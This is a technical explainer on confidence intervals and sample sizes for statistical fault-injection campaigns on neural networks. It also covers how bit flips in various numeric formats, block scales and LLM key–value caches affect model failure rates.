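After a campaign, experimenters usually report the narrower margin based on the measured rate p̂, which gives the interval

p̂ ± t × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

This is the Wald interval. It works well when a campaign finds hundreds of failures, as the network-wide campaign on ViT-Tiny did. When a campaign finds none, p̂ is 0 and the formula gives 0 ± 0, as though the experimenter had tested every fault.

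Bhaduri and colleagues followed their network-wide campaign with about 280 injections into each layer of ViT-Tiny. If a layer's true failure rate is 0.3%, the chance that 280 random injections all turn out harmless is 0.997^280, or 43%. When that happens, the estimate is 0 ± 0, which excludes the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate at most 57% of the time. Nearly all the intervals that miss lie below the true rate, so they make the network look safer than it is.

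### Why a larger sample may not help

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated campaigns in which it contains the true rate. This differs from the fault-tolerance coverage that Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) estimated in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*. The Wald interval's coverage can fall as n grows, rather than approaching 95% steadily. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that it climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and drops to 79.2% at 592.

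The drop comes from campaigns that find exactly one failure, which are about 15% of campaigns of this size. One failure in 591 trials gives an upper limit of 0.5006%, just above the true rate, but one failure in 592 gives 0.4997%, just below it, so these campaigns all miss the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by 953 trials, then falls to 85.2% at 954, when campaigns with two failures also start to miss it.

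The usual minimum of five or ten expected failures does not exclude such cases. Brown and colleagues showed that even in very large samples, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can fall to 87.5% with five expected failures and to 92.6% with ten. Bhaduri and colleagues cite the threshold of five to support their network-wide margin, which is based on 485 failures, far above that threshold. Their estimates for single layers are based on far fewer failures. For example, the 1.79% they report for each of two ViT-Tiny blocks corresponds to five failures.

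Worst-case coverage is even lower for finite populations. Wang (2015), in *Exact Optimal Confidence Intervals for Hypergeometric Parameters*, showed that the minimum coverage of commonly used approximate intervals is far below the nominal level at any sample size. *Some Remarks on Sprop*, a guide to a survey-sampling function in R, cites Wang for a minimum of n/N. This is the coverage when exactly one fault in the population is harmful. A sample of n faults from a population of N includes that fault with probability n/N, and every other sample gives 0 ± 0, which excludes the true rate. With 16,625 injections drawn from ResNet-20's 17,174,144 stuck-at faults, coverage would be about 0.1%. Such a miss hardly matters in practice, since the reported rate would be wrong by one in 17 million. Reporting zero for a layer that fails 0.3% of the time is a more serious mistake.

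Few statisticians still defend the Wald interval. Goldstein-Greenwood (2025), in *Poor performance of Wald CIs for proportions*, quotes a 2023 article by Andersson, who wanted statistics courses to stop teaching it as the recommended method and noted that it still appears in textbooks.

### Intervals that hold up at low rates

The alternatives below differ in what they guarantee. In the formulas, α is 1 minus the confidence level, or 0.05 for a 95% interval.

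The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but uses the standard error that each candidate rate p would imply, instead of the one estimated from p̂. It contains every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ t × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving that quadratic gives

(X + t²/2)/(n + t²) ± t√n/(n + t²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + t²/(4n)).

The Wilson interval's coverage is close to nominal for most failure rates but isn't guaranteed for any particular rate. Brown and colleagues found that in large samples a 95% Wilson interval covers only 83.8% of the time when the true rate is 0.1765/n, because a single failure raises the lower limit above the true rate. These misses overstate the failure rate, so they don't matter to an engineer who only needs an upper limit.

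The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count of X or fewer would have probability α/2, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count of X or more would have that probability. With independent draws, coverage is at least the nominal level for every p and n, but the interval is wider than most rates require. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on the guarantee, which is reasonable for a safety case.

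The exact hypergeometric interval applies the same two tail conditions to each possible number of harmful faults, K, using the distribution for sampling without replacement. It keeps every K that the data do not rule out, then divides the smallest and largest by N to get its endpoints. Its guarantee therefore holds for a finite fault list without approximation. Wang also derived the smallest exact one-sided intervals for this problem.

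A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what is known about p before the campaign. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the updated distribution is beta with parameters a + X and b + n − X, and the 95% interval runs between its 2.5% and 97.5% points. The Jeffreys prior sets a = b = 1/2. Given the prior and the data, p lies in the interval with 95% probability. This does not guarantee that the interval would contain a fixed true rate in 95% of repeated campaigns, although Brown and colleagues found that the Jeffreys interval has good coverage except in narrow ranges near 0 and 1. They modified the interval to correct the coverage there, and their changes included using the Clopper–Pearson upper limit when there are no failures.

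The table shows the results of all five methods for 280 injections into one block of ViT-Tiny. The block has 444,864 weights and so 14,235,648 possible bit flips. The last column gives the coverage when the true rate is 0.3%.

| 95% interval (%) | 0 failures | 1 failure | 5 failures | Coverage at 0.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −0.34 to 1.06 | 0.24 to 3.34 | 56.9 |
| Wilson | 0 to 1.35 | 0.06 to 1.99 | 0.77 to 4.11 | 94.7 |
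| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 1.31 | 0.01 to 1.97 | 0.58 to 4.12 | 98.9 |
| Exact hypergeometric | 0 to 1.31 | 0.01 to 1.97 | 0.58 to 4.12 | 98.9 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0 to 0.89 | 0.04 to 1.66 | 0.68 to 3.87 | 94.7 |

For two of the blocks, Bhaduri and colleagues published the Wald interval for five failures. All the alternatives have a higher upper limit, by half a point or more. With one failure, the Wald interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

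The hypergeometric and Clopper–Pearson rows agree because 280 is a negligible part of 14 million. In a small component, the population size matters more. For a normalisation layer in another block, Bhaduri and colleagues report a rate of 3.45%, or four failures in 116 tests, with an interval from 0.67% to 6.23%. The interval uses a finite population correction with N = 384, the number of weights in the component. But each weight has 32 bits that can flip, so the population is 12,288 faults and the sample is under 1% of it. With N = 12,288, the Wald interval runs from about 0.1% to 6.8%, and the exact interval from about 1% to 8.6%. Counting weights instead of bits therefore makes the reported interval too narrow, although it is harmless for a whole network.

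Researchers in fault-tolerant computing faced the rare-failure problem in the 1990s, since a good fault-tolerant system mishandles very few faults. In their 1999 paper, Cukier and colleagues examined whether the normal approximation was valid for such systems and derived limits without it for samples drawn separately from parts of the population. This is harder than for a single sample, because many combinations of rates in the parts give the same overall rate. Of the three statistics they considered for defining the limits, only one was practical to compute, and it was often more conservative than the other two. *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* (Cukier, Arlat and Powell, 1998) had introduced a Bayesian alternative, which calculates the mean, variance and higher moments of the posterior distribution and fits a standard curve to them.

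### When no injection causes a failure

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n harmless injections in a row is (1 − p)^n. A rate is hard to reconcile with a clean campaign if it would produce one less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, this bound is close to 3/n once n reaches a few dozen. For 280 injections with no failures, it is 1.06%. The table's 1.31% is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Sampling without replacement makes a run with no failures slightly less likely than (1 − p)^n, so the bound remains valid for a finite population.

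Observing a few failures raises the bound but doesn't change the method. The *ExactCIone vignette*, a guide to another R package, gives 95% upper limits of 2.996, 4.744, 6.296 and 7.754 for the expected number of events after observing zero, one, two and three. Dividing these limits by the number of injections, n, gives approximate upper bounds on the failure rate. For example, one failure in 1,000 injections gives an upper bound of about 0.47%.

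Bhaduri and colleagues report several clean results when they test bit positions separately, and these are far from equally informative:

| What they injected | Clean tests | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Tiny, sign bit | 5 | 45% |
| ViT-Tiny, 23 mantissa bits together | 115 | 2.6% |
| ViT-Small, bit 23 | 351 | 0.85% |
| ViT-Small, 23 mantissa bits together | 4,600 | 0.065% |

The mantissa is the part of a floating-point number that holds its digits. The bounds of 2.6% for ViT-Tiny and 0.065% for ViT-Small apply to the average over its 23 bit positions. Each position in ViT-Tiny had only five tests, so the bound for a single position is again 45%. Each position in ViT-Small had about 200 tests, which gives a bound of 1.5%. A low average can hide a position that causes failures more often. Ruospo and colleagues report that their exhaustive ResNet-20 campaign found no failures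 for bits 0 to 19, which suggests that at least one of the three highest mantissa bits, 20 to 22, did cause some.

Bhaduri and colleagues got their samples of five from the sample-size formula, which gives n = 5 for an assumed failure rate of 0.1% in these bits and a margin of three percentage points at 95% confidence. But if the true rate were 5%, all five injections would still be harmless 77% of the time. The small margin therefore depends on the assumed rate, which five injections could hardly have disproved. Bhaduri and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and treat the larger ViT-Small campaign as the remedy, which it largely is.

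After only five tests, a Bayesian bound depends heavily on the prior. A beta prior with a = 1 and b = 99 has a mean of 1% and puts 95% of its probability below 2.98%. Five tests without a failure lower that bound only to 2.84%. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), which favours no rate over any other, the same five tests give a bound of 39%. A Bayesian report of a rare failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the prior.

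To bound a failure rate below one in a million at 95% confidence, an experimenter needs about three million injections without a failure, or 4.6 million at 99%. Three million injections take almost a week at 0.19 seconds each, the speed of the exhaustive ResNet-20 campaign, and 11 months at ten seconds each. The network's true failure rate also has to be well below the target. If it were half of one in a million, 78% of campaigns of three million injections would produce at least one failure and miss the bound.

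In a finite population, the exact calculation can save some of this work. A network the size of ResNet-20 has 8,587,072 single-bit flips, so a rate below one in a million means at most eight harmful flips. Ruling out nine takes about 2.4 million tests without a failure. The saving is larger for short lists. For example, suppose that 280 of the 384 flips of one bit position in ViT-Tiny's final normalisation layer have been tested and all were harmless. If two of the 384 were harmful, the chance of missing both would be (104 × 103)/(384 × 383), or 7.3%. If three were harmful, the chance of missing all of them would be 1.9%. At 95% confidence, at most two of the 384 are harmful, or 0.52%, which is half of what the binomial bound gives.

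### Absolute and relative margins

A margin of error of one percentage point is useful for a failure rate of 30% but too wide to be of much use for a rate of 0.1%. Ruospo and colleagues give the example of an estimate of 0.16% with a five-point margin, which means the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.16%. They conclude that safety-critical work needs smaller margins, down to 0.01 percentage points.

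Combining an absolute error margin with a low assumed failure rate can give a sample too small to be likely to show any failures. With p = 0.001, a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, the sample-size formula gives 67 injections. If the assumed rate is right, 94% of such campaigns find no failures. The exact 99% upper bound after 67 injections without a failure is 6.6%, so the uncertainty is much larger than the one-point margin used to choose the sample size.

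One can set the margin as a fraction r of the rate instead. Substituting e = r × p into the formula for a large population gives

n = t²(1 − p)/(r²p).

Estimating a failure rate of 0.1% to within 10% of its value, at 99% confidence, takes about 665,000 injections. For ResNet-20's rate of 1.16%, it takes about 57,000. Both campaigns would find roughly 660 failures, because n × p is approximately t²/r² when p is small. Relative precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures found. With 485 failures, the ViT-Tiny campaign estimates the failure rate to within about 12% of its value, whatever the size of the network.

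A relative margin suits an engineer who will multiply p by the soft error rate, because a 10% error in p becomes a 10% error in the product. It is less suitable for showing that a rate is below some limit, because it becomes unattainable as p approaches zero. A one-sided upper bound shows this more directly.

### Many intervals at once

A 99% confidence level applies to a single interval. ResNet-20 has 20 layers, so estimating a failure rate for each of 32 bit positions in each layer gives 640 intervals. If each has 99% coverage, an average of 6.4 will not contain the true rate, and if the misses are independent, the chance that all 640 are correct is about 0.16%. Ruospo and colleagues analysed 140 fault lists in 2025, mostly at 99% confidence, so one would expect one or two misses even if every interval had its stated coverage.

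This matters for claims that depend on all the intervals together or on whichever estimate turned out highest, but not for a layer chosen in advance. One such claim is "no bit position in any layer fails more than 1% of the time". The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability among the intervals. For 99% confidence in all 640 at once, each interval is allowed an error probability of 0.01/640, or 0.0016%. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the correction works whether or not the intervals are independent.

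Requiring the confidence level to hold across all groups at once raises the multiplier t from 2.58 to 4.32, so keeping the same worst-case margin takes only about 2.8 times as many injections in each group. For campaigns with no observed failures, the upper bound at 95% overall confidence rises from 3/n to about 9.5/n.

Bhaduri and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 11.11% for ViT-Tiny's final normalisation layer and 4.29% for the next most fragile layer. They called the final normalisation layer statistically separable from all the transformer blocks because the 95% intervals did not overlap. The two intervals do overlap after correction for 15 layers, but overlap is a crude criterion. The difference between the two rates is about three standard errors, and a direct test still supports the conclusion after correction for 14 comparisons, with a p-value of about 0.03, though by a smaller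 margin than the published intervals suggest.

The highest of many estimates also tends to be one that chance has pushed up. When the same team sampled the final normalisation layer again, in a later campaign on individual components, the estimate was lower, at 8.62%. A drop is expected after selecting the highest estimate, and chance alone could easily explain the difference.

### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

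The intervals so far assume that the experimenter fixes n in advance. The iterative method of Ruospo and colleagues instead injects faults in batches and stops once the margin is small enough. With a Wald margin, an estimate that happens to be too low also has a margin that is too small, so campaigns with low estimates stop sooner than those with high estimates.

Suppose the target is a margin of 0.1 point at 99% confidence and the first batch has 1,849 faults, enough for a worst-case margin of three points. If the true rate is 0.15%, 6.2% of campaigns find no failure in that batch. Their calculated margin is then zero, so sampling stops with an estimated rate of zero, which is wrong by 0.15 points. At 99% confidence, only 1% of campaigns should miss by more than the target margin, so the first batch alone produces about six times the permitted share of misses, and later batches can add more.

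Replacing the Wald interval with an exact one removes the false bound of zero, but the guarantee of an ordinary exact interval covers only one look at a fixed sample size. An experimenter who checks the interval after every batch has many chances to see it exclude the true failure rate, and a stopping rule can make the experiment more likely to end at one of those times.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each injection, with a guarantee for the whole series: the chance that any of them ever excludes the true value is at most α. The experimenter can look as often as desired, stop for any reason, and still quote the latest interval. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, constructed one for yes-or-no outcomes in a finite population, which is exactly the setting of SFI. It works as follows:

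1. Before the campaign, choose a "working prior", a set of probabilities for every possible number of harmful faults K.
2. After each injection, update those probabilities with the hypergeometric formula.
3. For each K, divide its original probability by its updated one.
4. Keep every K for which this ratio is below 1/α, which is 20 at 95% confidence.

At the true K, the ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who plays a fair game and can't go into debt. It starts at 1, and whatever has happened so far, its expected value after the next injection equals its present value. Such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the true K stays in the set throughout the campaign with at least 95% probability. This holds for any working prior that gives every K some probability and does not depend on the data. A poor prior only makes the intervals wider. If the campaign tests all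 N faults, the set shrinks to the true K.

In one demonstration, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas drew balls from an urn with 650 green and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, the 95% confidence sequence showed that green was in the majority, so the experimenter could have stopped there without having planned to.

When failures are rare, the freedom to stop noticeably raises the upper limit. After 280 injections without a failure in a large population, a uniform working prior gives an upper limit of 3.0%, more than twice the Clopper–Pearson limit of 1.31%. A prior concentrated on low rates (beta with a = 1 and b = 99) reduces it to 1.5%. An optimistic prior can't produce false confidence here, as it can in the Bayesian interval, because the guarantee holds even if the true rate is 50%. An experimenter who expects few failures can therefore use such a prior safely if they choose it before the first injection.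 Anyone who monitors several layers at once still has to divide α among them.

Some campaigns record a number for each fault, such as the share of images whose prediction changed, instead of a yes or no. Binomial and hypergeometric intervals do not apply to such data. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2026) reviews intervals for the average of any values between 0 and 1. The oldest, Hoeffding's, has a half-width of √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) and is valid for any sample size, but it ignores the variance of the values. For 280 injections the half-width is 8.1 percentage points, even if nearly every fault changes nothing. Later intervals account for the finite population and the measured variance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas provide a confidence sequence that does the same, so an experimenter who records image shares can also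 stop early without losing the guarantee.

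## Why one bit position dominates, and how numeric formats differ

Most networks in the main SFI studies store their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), and nearly all failures in those networks come from flips in bit 30, the most significant bit of the exponent. Flipping this bit can multiply an ordinary weight by more than 10³⁸, while flipping any of the other 31 bits usually shrinks the weight or changes it slightly.

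### Flipping the bits of one weight

FP32 follows IEEE 754, the main standard for floating-point arithmetic. Bit 31 holds the sign, bits 30 to 23 hold the exponent, and bits 22 to 0 hold the mantissa. If E is the exponent field read as a whole number and m is the mantissa read as a fraction between 0 and 1, the value is

(−1)^sign × (1 + m) × 2^(E − 127).

The standard reserves the two extreme values of E. When E = 0, the number is either zero or too small for the usual form. When E = 255, the value is infinity if the mantissa is zero and "not a number" (NaN) otherwise.

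The weight 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2^−5, so its mantissa is 0.6 and its exponent field is 122, or 01111010 in binary. These are the results of flipping one bit:

| Bit | Field | Effect | 0.05 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | Sign | Reverses the sign | −0.05 |
| 30 | Exponent | Multiplies by 2^128 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 29 | Exponent | Divides by 2^64 | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 28 | Exponent | Divides by 2^32 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
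| 27 | Exponent | Divides by 65,536 | 0.0000008 |
| 26 | Exponent | Divides by 256 | 0.0002 |
| 25 | Exponent | Multiplies by 16 | 0.8 |
| 24 | Exponent | Divides by 4 | 0.0125 |
| 23 | Exponent | Doubles | 0.1 |
| 22 | Mantissa | Subtracts a third | 0.034 |
| 0 | Mantissa | Changes the ninth decimal place | 0.05 |

Counting exponent bits from 0, flipping bit j multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by that factor if the bit was 1. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to derive the expected error from random flips. In a weight of 0.05, most of the high exponent bits are 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight to almost nothing, which is much like deleting one weight from a network that has hundreds of thousands.

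Bit 30 is 0 in every weight with magnitude below 2. It contributes 128 to E, so if it is 1, E is at least 128 and the magnitude is at least 2^1. As long as bit 30 is 0, the magnitude stays below 2 whatever the other bits are, so no other single flip can raise a weight from below 2 to 2 or more.

*Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) reports the same boundary for FP32 and FP16, the 16-bit format. Weights with magnitudes below 2 have one dangerous bit, and those above 2 have several. In FP32, a weight of 2.5 has a 1 in bit 30, so flipping that bit reduces the weight to practically zero. The exponent bits below it are all 0, so flipping one of them increases the weight. Flipping bit 29 gives 4.6 × 10¹⁹, and flipping bit 28 gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. Few trained weights have magnitudes above 2, and the same paper cites evidence that most weights in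 certain pretrained models lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

Numbers from 1 up to 2 have an exponent field of 127, or 01111111, so flipping its top bit makes it 255, the value reserved for infinity and NaN. A stored 1 becomes infinity, and anything between 1 and 2 becomes NaN, which spreads through every sum that includes it. Ordinary weights seldom reach 1, but the scale parameters of normalization layers usually start training at exactly 1, and many stay close to it.

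Zero is unusual too, because its exponent field is 0. Flipping bit 30 raises the field to 128 and turns zero into 2, which is large for a weight but far below 10³⁷.

### The same weight in other formats

BF16 is a 16-bit format that keeps FP32's eight exponent bits but cuts the mantissa to seven bits. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. FP8 comes in two versions, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. INT8 and INT4 represent a value as an eight-bit or four-bit integer multiplied by a scale. The table gives the worst result of a single bit flip in the weight 0.05. The integer scales cover the range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the floating-point formats are unscaled.

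| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Worst result for 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 3,277 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 3,072 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 13 |
| 16-bit posit | no fixed fields after the sign | −22.4 |
| INT8 | 8-bit whole number | −0.45 |
| INT4 | 4-bit whole number | −0.5 |

BF16 has the same exponent field as FP32, so flipping its top exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a weight by the same huge factor. In FP16 the factor is only 2^16, or 65,536, but that still turns a weight of 0.05 into about 3,277, far outside the range the network learned to handle. In both formats, the boundary is still at 2, and values between 1 and 2 still become infinity or NaN.

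An INT8 weight behaves differently. With a range of ±0.5, the scale is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, so a weight of 0.05 is stored as 13, the nearest whole number to 0.05/0.0039. The top bit of an 8-bit signed integer counts for −128, so flipping it turns 13 into −115, which represents −0.45. The weight is badly wrong, but its magnitude is no larger than that of other weights the layer might contain.

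The danger therefore comes from the gap between the format's range and the data's range. FP32 can represent numbers up to 3.4 × 10³⁸, but a network uses almost none of that range. The 2017 accelerator study by Li, Hari and colleagues found that error propagation depends strongly on the data type and the range of values.

Scaling can close the gap for FP8 as well. Suppose a layer multiplies its weights by 896 before storing them in E4M3, so that the largest weight, 0.5, becomes 448, the largest number in the format. The weight 0.05 is then stored as 44, and its top exponent bit is already 1. Flipping that bit shrinks the weight to about 0.0002. Flipping it can still enlarge weights below about 0.002, but the result can't exceed 0.5 unless it is the bit pattern that E4M3 reserves for NaN.

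Posits, an alternative to IEEE 754, have no fixed exponent field. A run of identical bits after the sign gives the rough size, and numbers near 1 need only a short run, which leaves more bits for precision. In a 16-bit posit with two exponent bits, flipping the first bit of the run turns 0.05 into 14.4. Flipping the sign bit turns it into −22.4, because posits store negative numbers in two's complement, as integers do, so changing the sign bit alone also changes the size. For a weight of 0.05, the largest error from a single bit flip is therefore smaller in this posit format than in FP16 but larger than in INT8, though neither format comparison discussed below tested posits on a network.

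Bacellar and colleagues argue that fewer bits make a network more resilient. In their analysis, each stored bit flips independently with a small probability q. For a weight stored as a B-bit integer, the mean squared error is then about

q × (4^B − 1)/3,

which falls quickly as B decreases. But the formula measures the error in steps of the integer, and with fewer bits each step has to be larger to cover the same range. For a range of ±0.5, a step is 0.0039 in INT8 and 0.071 in INT4. Multiplying by the square of the step gives a mean squared error of about 0.34q per weight in INT8 and 0.43q in INT4. By this measure, going from eight bits to four gains nothing. The large gain comes from replacing the exponent with a fixed range.

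*SBFA* (2025) shows that flipping one deliberately chosen bit in an INT8 weight is often enough to ruin a language model, even though the resulting error is bounded.

### Failure rates per bit and per weight

Ruospo and colleagues measured the true failure rates for stuck-at faults in the FP32 weights of two networks by testing every fault. In MobileNetV2, none of the 4,407,168 faults tested at each of the 23 mantissa positions caused a failure. In both networks, bit 30 was the only position whose failure rate was far from zero.

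The paper describes the failure rate for bit 30 as close to 50%, which is too high for ResNet-20. The network's overall failure rate is 1.16%, and each bit position accounts for 1/32 of all faults, so even if every failure came from bit 30, the rate for that position would be only 1.16% × 32, or 37%. Half of the stuck-at faults change nothing, so at most 74% of actual flips in bit 30 cause a failure. The same calculation gives at most 71% for MobileNetV2, whereas Bhaduri and colleagues found a rate of about 87% in vision transformers.

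Some exploded weights do no harm because they multiply an input of zero. The activation function limits the damage from others. ResNet-20 uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Bacellar and colleagues show that a large positive error passes through ReLU at full size, while a large negative error can only reduce the output to zero. A weight that explodes in the negative direction may therefore only set one output to zero, which the rest of the network can often tolerate.

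If only the top exponent bit matters and every flip of it causes a failure, the failure rate per flip is 1/32 (3.1%) in FP32 and 1/16 (6.3%) in BF16. But if every bit in memory is equally likely to flip, the FP32 and BF16 versions of a network fail equally often, because the FP32 version has twice as many bits and so suffers twice as many flips. Multiplying the failure rate per flip by the number of bits per weight makes the formats comparable. The result is the number of dangerous bits per weight, which is one for both formats in this example and about 0.74 (2.3% × 32) for ResNet-20.

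An experiment by Bacellar and colleagues supports this way of counting. They trained small networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on four datasets, flipped bits at random throughout the weights, and averaged about 100 trials at each error rate. The FP32 and FP16 versions both fell to random guessing at an error rate of about one bit in 100,000. A network of this size that classifies 28-by-28-pixel digits has about 203,000 weights, so that rate flips about 65 bits in FP32 and 33 in FP16. In both formats, an average of about two of those flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight, which would explain why both fail at about the same error rate.

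Networks with one-bit weights stayed usable up to about one flipped bit in 1,000. These results come from sweeps on small networks, so they rank the formats but don't give failure rates for single flips.

For language models, rankings of numeric formats by resilience conflict. *Not All Errors Are Equal* ranks quantized integers as most resilient, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16, and attributes BF16's last place to its large exponent field. That explains why BF16 does worse than FP16, but not why it does worse than FP32, whose exponent field is the same size. If each trial flipped a random bit, BF16 would look worse than FP32 simply because its top exponent bit is one of 16 bits rather than one of 32. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the ranking.

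*LLM-PRISM* (2026) studied permanent faults during training and ranked FP8 first, BF16 second and FP16 last, based on how much perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, varied across training runs. Among runs that did not diverge, perplexity rose by up to about 600% in FP16, compared with about 400% in BF16. FP8 runs either absorbed the faults or diverged. A format that makes a run crash can look good on this measure, because the crash prevents a bad model from being trained to the end unnoticed. The ranking may well be different for soft errors during inference, when the weights are already fixed.

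Switching formats can also lower accuracy when no fault occurs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* converted one type of layer in the language model Phi from FP16 to INT8 and tested it on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set. With one fault in the computation of the first output token, accuracy rose from 79.35% to 81.74%. Without a fault, it fell from 84.00% to 82.93%. On these figures, the conversion raises average accuracy only if such a fault occurs in more than about 31% of answers. Converting makes more sense for a team that already wants INT8 for its speed or memory savings.

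### When many weights share one scale

Quantized formats have a different weak point. The stored integers mean nothing without their scale, and a flip in the scale changes every weight that uses it. In the common scheme that Bacellar and colleagues analyse, a layer recovers each weight as

ŵ = S × (w − Z),

where w is the stored integer, S is a floating-point scale and Z is an integer offset called the zero point. A flip in w affects one weight. A flip in Z shifts all the weights in the layer by the same amount, and a flip in S multiplies them all by the same factor. If S is an FP32 number below 1, its own bit 30 can multiply the whole layer by 2^128.

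Random faults rarely flip a scale bit because there are so few of them. Each of ResNet-20's largest layers has 36,864 weights. Stored in INT8 with a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point, one such layer would have 294,952 bits. Only 40 of those belong to the scale and zero point, so about one random flip in 7,400 would hit them. The same layer in FP32 has 36,864 top exponent bits, one in each weight, while the INT8 version has only one, in the scale.

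A random sample of 16,000 faults in the INT8 layer has about a 5% chance of including the top exponent bit of the scale. Since the interval describes the average over all bits, missing that bit hardly affects the estimated failure rate. But an engineer who wants to know whether a single flip can destroy the layer should inject faults into the 40 shared bits directly, which takes 40 tests.

Newer formats use many more scales. The microscaling (MX) formats divide a tensor into small blocks, typically of 32 numbers, and give each block its own scale, as *Activation Outliers Matter* (2026) describes. In the original version, the scale is a power of two stored as an 8-bit exponent. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 four-bit numbers with an E4M3 scale for each block, after a first scaling of the whole tensor (*MicroQonv* (2026) compares the two designs). The smaller blocks reduce rounding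 error, but they also make the scales a larger share of the memory:

| Format | Numbers per block | Bits per block | Share of bits in the block scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INT8, one scale for the layer above | 36,864 | 294,952 | 0.01% (with zero point) |
| MXFP8 | 32 | 264 | 3.0% |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 136 | 5.9% |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 72 | 11.1% |

In the MX formats, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that has as many exponent bits as FP32. When the scale is below 1, as is usual for weights, flipping its top bit multiplies all 32 numbers by 2^128. There is one such bit per 32 weights, compared with one per weight in FP32 or BF16. These bits make up 0.7% of all bits in MXFP4 and 3.1% in FP32. If every flip of these bits caused a failure, MXFP4 would have a much lower failure rate than FP32, but each flip would corrupt 32 weights instead of one.

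NVFP4's block scales can't grow that much. Flipping the top exponent bit of an E4M3 scale changes 16 weights by a factor of 256, and the scale can't exceed the format's maximum of 448. Apart from the NaN pattern, only a flip in the scale for the whole tensor can push the weights far beyond their normal range.

These figures follow from the layouts, and measured failure rates could differ. For example, most flips in the other high bits of an MX scale would shrink a block's values to almost zero, which a network may tolerate. Bacellar and colleagues derive the error caused by a corrupted scale but don't report failure rates for scales separately from those for ordinary weights.

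### How activations differ from weights

Activations range more widely than weights. After ReLU, many are exactly zero and others are well above 2, so the dangerous bit position varies from value to value. This helps explain why Bires and colleagues found that flipping the same bit, whether bit 27 or bit 30, sharply reduced accuracy for some ResNet8 activations and hardly affected it for others.

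Flipping bit 30 enlarges values below 2 and shrinks larger ones. Flipping bit 27 instead divides values between about 0.00003 and 2 by 65,536 and multiplies values from 2 to about 131,000 by the same factor. An activation of 5 becomes 327,680 when bit 27 flips and almost zero when bit 30 does. Value-based sampling exploits this dependence on the stored value.

Unlike a corrupted weight, an activation fault normally disappears after one inference. But language models save some activations in a key–value cache to avoid reprocessing the same text, and a server may reuse part of that cache for many requests that begin with the same instructions. A bit flip in the cache persists, as it would in a weight, but affects only the requests that read the corrupted entry.

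In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured the effect of such flips in Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. They injected 150 single flips at each of the 16 BF16 bit positions, choosing a random cached value each time, and compared responses of up to 128 tokens with fault-free ones. Between 2 and 32 requests shared each corrupted value. The table gives the share of injections that changed at least one response and the share that made all the responses incoherent or repetitive. The brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

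| BF16 bit | Field | Changed any response (%) | Collapse (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Sign | 89 (83 to 93) | 0 (0 to 2.5) |
| 14 | Top exponent bit | 100 (98 to 100) | 85 (78 to 90) |
| 13 | Exponent | 93 (87 to 96) | 16 (11 to 23) |
| 12 | Exponent | 93 (87 to 96) | 16 (11 to 23) |
| 11 | Exponent | 91 (86 to 95) | 0.7 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| 6 | Top mantissa bit | 88 (82 to 92) | 0 (0 to 2.5) |
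| 0 | Lowest mantissa bit | 64 (56 to 71) | 0 (0 to 2.5) |

The collapses at bits 12 and 13 probably come from cached values of 2 or more. For those values, flipping bit 13 multiplies the value by 2^64 and flipping bit 12 multiplies it by 2^32, while flipping bit 14 shrinks it. If about 16% of the cached values were that large, about 16% of injections at bits 12 and 13 would cause collapse, as would about 84% of those at bit 14, which is very close to the observed rates. This explanation is a guess, because Yamamoto and Matsuura don't report the distribution of the values.

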